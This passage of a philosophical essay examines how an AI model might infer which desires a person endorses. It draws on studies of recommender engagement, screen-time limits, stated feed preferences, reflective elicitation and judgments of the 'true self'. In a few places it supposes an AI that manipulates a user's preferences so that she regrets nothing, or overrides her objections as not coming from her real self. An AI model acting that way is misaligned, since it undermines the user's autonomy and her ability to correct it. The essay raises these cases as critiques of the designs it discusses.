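The potter's assistant can take account of her wish to be more patient only if it knows about it. It may have her messages, a record of what she watches and buys, and her answers to its questions. It might use these to find out whether she endorses a motive, whether acting on the motive would benefit her, or whether she has given permission to act on it. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for another. If she laughs throughout a video of her rival's kiln collapsing, she is probably enjoying it. But she may be ashamed of enjoying it, and she hasn't asked for more videos like it.

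### Clicks and viewing time

Social media companies have long used people's behaviour to guess what they want. Their recommender systems choose posts by predicting how each user will respond. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown quotes a simplified formula for scoring a post. The score is the probability of a like, plus 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, minus points for signs of clickbait or a fake account. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 10 per cent chance of a comment and a 5 per cent chance of a share gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 point from those three terms.

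Brown argues that nobody can infer second-order desires from signals such as viewing time. Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next. He may like such videos and want more of them. The second video may have caught his eye even though he doesn't care which kind he sees. He may also think it a waste of time and prefer the first kind, or something different from both. He may have watched it because he hated it, or not watched it at all because his wife had started talking to him. In every case, the system records twelve seconds and shows him more of the same. Brown adds that pausing at a flashy video is hardly a decision.

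Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, points out that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments. A system built to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about people's reactions than about their judgments.

The argument is convincing for a twelve-second view, but it doesn't cover everything people do. If the man deletes the app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Wednesday, that is fairly good evidence that he is at odds with his desire to use it. Some of what people do on social media is also quite deliberate. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as caring and tradition, with the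 values a language model found in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values were the same, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

Posts from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with those people's stated values. The values X's algorithm favoured when promoting some of those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with their stated values. The table gives the results by party.

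| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people often reply to posts to disagree with them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so its algorithm may be learning from people's disagreements. The study's figures for likes, reposts and replies come from only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, following an account or reposting an article seems to reveal something about what a person stands for. It is less clear how much it reveals about identification, because someone might repost compassionate articles mainly so that her friends will see them.

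### Limits that people set for themselves

A person who restricts her own future behaviour seems to provide much better evidence. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants completed four surveys, three weeks apart, and kept the app for six weeks after the last one.

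One randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. When they reached a limit, the app closed, and in most cases they couldn't override the limit immediately. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access.

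A separate random draw decided who would be paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Those offered the payment cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues conclude that social media use is habit-forming. Using a mathematical model that combines habit with self-control, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, though this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The participants may also not have been typical, because they volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the coronavirus pandemic.

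In *Recommended Selves*, Brown treats the link between this experiment and Frankfurt's unwilling addict as straightforward. But the economists define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. This definition compares choices made at different times, and it doesn't mention desires about desires.

A student who loves watching videos has an exam on Friday. On Monday she limits herself to 30 minutes a day, because she knows she will lose track of time. She also sets an alarm, because she knows she will want to stay in bed. She is no more ashamed of wanting to watch videos than of wanting to sleep. To set the limit, she needs only a desire to pass the exam and a correct forecast of her own behaviour. Even Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, could set a limit if he wanted to be awake for something the next morning.

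Some of the other results fit identification better. People with limits reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal, and that they were less likely to use their phones mindlessly or for longer than they had intended. Keeping a limit for twelve weeks also looks like one of Bratman's policies. However, someone who spends 90 minutes a day on her phone when her ideal is 60 may be happy for the desire to use it to move her for the first 60. The surveys had also encouraged participants to set limits that matched their stated ideals, and Allcott and colleagues think the effect would have been smaller otherwise. The limits therefore partly reflect people's survey answers.

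There is also some evidence of benefit. The people who received payments scored higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better and avoid distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no statistically significant change.

Screen-time limits are most useful as evidence of permission. If a woman sets a 30-minute limit on Instagram, she has told the blocking app to close Instagram after 30 minutes, whether she set the limit out of shame or because of an exam. She hasn't told it to close YouTube, even if it could infer that she would like to spend less time there too.

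### Ranking posts by what people say they want

A company could also ask its users what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, would have shown, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

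Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much the answers about the recent tweets varied. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. So, at least for political tweets, people said they preferred a different ranking from the one that kept them on the site longer.

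Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of the same 20 or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, and readers had felt happier after reading them. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

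Asking people what they wanted to see mainly reduced the hostility aimed at their own political side. If engagement algorithms promoted hostility only by exploiting impulses that people disown, we would expect asking to reduce hostility towards both sides. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own side may be partly a deliberate preference. If so, many people may identify with some of their hostility, like the man who is proud of his grudge.

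The evidence for this is limited, because the simulation could choose only from about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. In a variant of the feed, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but the preference for civility came from the researchers.

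An answer to the question about tweets works much like an instruction, so it gives the company permission to show more of them. It is less reliable evidence of what a person endorses, because someone might say yes to celebrity gossip that she is ashamed of enjoying, or to reports about a famine because she thinks she ought to read them.

### Guided reflection

People might give more considered answers if someone helped them think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that uses conversation to help them. In the first study, 21 people watched a blue agent pick apples on a small grid divided among four owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. Each person explained their verdicts on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features had mattered to them and suggested others. They replied, and could revise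 their earlier answers if their idea of respect had changed. The system then asked about the example whose classification was most uncertain. A language model used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases.

The predictions were 68 per cent accurate, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective conversation. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and accuracy was 65 per cent with the conversation and 53 per cent without it. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own verdicts was 79 per cent accurate there. So the conversation seems most useful when there isn't time to collect many verdicts.

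These studies tested whether reflection makes people's later verdicts easier to predict, not whether people identified with those verdicts. Participants in the first study also judged a blue agent's conduct rather than their own motives. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to revise their answers.

In interviews, some participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues count this in favour of reflection, but it also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The study tested the predictions against verdicts that participants gave after the conversation. Suppose the system persuaded a woman that it is respectful to collect rubbish before picking apples. A model that had read the conversation would then predict her verdicts better than one that hadn't, partly because the conversation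 had changed them.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Full-Stack Alignment*. After a long conversation, it is hard to distinguish what a user would have said unprompted from what the AI suggested and she accepted. They propose to reduce the problem by being stricter about what counts as a value. One approach they favour represents values as *attentional policies*, the things a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice, provided they are not merely a means to something else. If she says she wants to live healthily, an assistant might ask what she means and learn that she cares more about vitality and enjoying exercise than about good test results. Attentional policies resemble Bratman's policies about what to treat as a reason.

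*Full-Stack Alignment* mostly makes proposals, but it also describes an earlier test by Oliver Klingefjord and others of a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviewed Americans about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first said it should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible, but on reflection they mentioned things like giving her a chance to consult mentors she trusts. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph of which values people considered wiser. Afterwards, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

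The high figure is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but people can accept a procedure that misdescribes them. A woman who began by citing the Bible and ended by talking about mentors may have discovered what she had cared about all along, or the interview may have led her away from a firm conviction. The method aims to filter out ideological slogans, and "follow the Bible" can sound like one, but it might be exactly what she values.

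Edelman and colleagues also propose assistants that would look after a person's values over time. They list three unanswered questions about this proposal. The first is how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation. The second is whether values elicited this way would reliably guide an AI in ways users would endorse. The third is how reliably language models apply values across contexts, and whether larger models do better.

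### Endorsement in hindsight

If people change as they reflect, a designer might prefer the judgment they reach at the end. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a mathematical condition of this kind. They write τ for the whole course of events over some period, including changes in what the person wants and believes. They write θ_T for her preferences at the end of the period, and D_refl(τ; θ_T) for how dissatisfied she would then be with what happened. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would judge that a readily available alternative had been better. An AI may follow a plan only if

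D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

where ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. If the potter's assistant recommends two years abroad, she must not end them wishing too strongly that she had stayed at home.

This condition does little to help her choose, because she would be glad of either option afterwards. An AI could also satisfy it by turning her into someone who regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on the AI's influence. The AI compares the preferences it expects her to have under its plan with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention.

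Suppose that without the assistant's influence, the potter would keep giving craft a weight of 0.5. With it, the weight would be 0.53 after six months, then 0.57, 0.61 and 0.65. The differences from the baseline are 0.03, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.15, which add up to 0.36. If the designers allow a total of 0.3, the assistant may not follow this plan. A separate cap on the difference at each step keeps the assistant from changing her too suddenly.

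The calculation is easy with invented weights, but Kanwal and Tran offer only a sketch and have not tried to measure real ones. They leave open how to estimate a person's preferences, how to elicit her dissatisfaction, and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, since education is supposed to change people. They also review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to shape those preferences. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. An interview at the end of the two years might therefore create some of the approval it records.

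Approving of what happened is also different from identifying with the motive that led to it. The man who quarrelled with his friend may be glad a year later that the friendship ended and still be ashamed of the resentment that ended it. His approval would be some evidence that the break was good for him, but it would not mean his assistant had permission to cause it, since he hadn't approved at the time.

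### Other people's opinions of a true self

Instead of asking, an AI could form its own opinion of who someone really is, as friends and relatives often do. Experiments suggest that people's own morals influence such opinions. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, reports three studies, including the one about Mark, the evangelical Christian who is attracted to men. In the first, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In the second, the result held, and people's own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be.

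The study of Mark tested a rival explanation, that people think feelings are deeper than beliefs. If that fully explained their judgments, liberals and conservatives should have agreed about both the evangelical Mark and the secular one, but they didn't. This makes it harder to use ordinary judgments about the true self to support a theory based on either feelings or considered judgments.

Later work suggests the tendency to see a good true self is widespread. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (2018), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found it even among Americans with a low opinion of other people. They also found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

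Participants' values influenced their answers about Mark but did not fully determine them, since more than a third of liberals thought that only the secular Mark's negative feelings about same-sex couples expressed his true self. Some participants may also have used "true self" to express approval, without holding any theory about Mark's psychology.

The story told participants what Mark felt and what he believed, and they still disagreed about which was deeper. A friend or an AI with years of his messages would have far more to go on than strangers reading a short story, but the messages might only provide more examples of the same feelings and beliefs.

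Suppose a developer pays people to read users' histories and mark the desires that reflect who each user really is, then trains a model on their answers. The model would probably learn to treat the evangelical Mark's attraction as his real self if most annotators were liberal, and it might learn to treat his faith that way if most were conservative. The developer could easily miss this, because annotators who share a moral outlook would tend to agree, and developers often take agreement as a sign of good data. A language model might also pick up such tendencies from ordinary writing about people, although these experiments did not test any models.

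Users may believe what a system implies about them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, whose social media feed contains many posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and begins to see less of her relatives. The system actually chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. An assistant that told her directly who she was might influence her even more. If it could also act on that description, it could dismiss her objections as not coming from her real self, as Berlin feared.

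### What asking can settle

If the assistant asks Mark himself, he no longer depends on what strangers think of his attraction or his faith. Asking works best when the question is about something the assistant might do. If a man Mark likes has invited him to dinner, the assistant can ask whether to accept, and a yes gives it permission. If it instead asks Mark who he really is, he may answer that he is a Christian first and still want to go to the dinner.

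A person's answer about what he identifies with may be wrong, because people can be mistaken about their motives or give the answer they would like to be true. Asking several times, or in several ways, may show that the answer changes, but a person can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Sometimes people don't yet know what they identify with. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with bisexual characters and lesbian storylines, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If both services had shown her only what she asked for, she might have missed these hints. Brown suggests that a system could tell users what it has noticed and ask whether they want more of it, which leaves the decision to them. An explanation of how the system reached its conclusion would have helped Farah too. But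 such a question can steer people, and it could put someone in danger if a hostile relative saw it.

Many users also ignore the controls that social media companies provide, so an assistant can't expect people to answer questions constantly. It can save its questions for decisions that are important or hard to reverse, and rely on past instructions for the rest.

Asking people helps much less with Yudkowsky's proposal, which depends on what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were. The potter can say that she wishes she were more patient and how much that matters to her, but she can only guess whether she would take the residency if she were. An AI that claimed to know better could not check its prediction by asking her. It might help her become more patient and then ask, but by then it would have influenced her.
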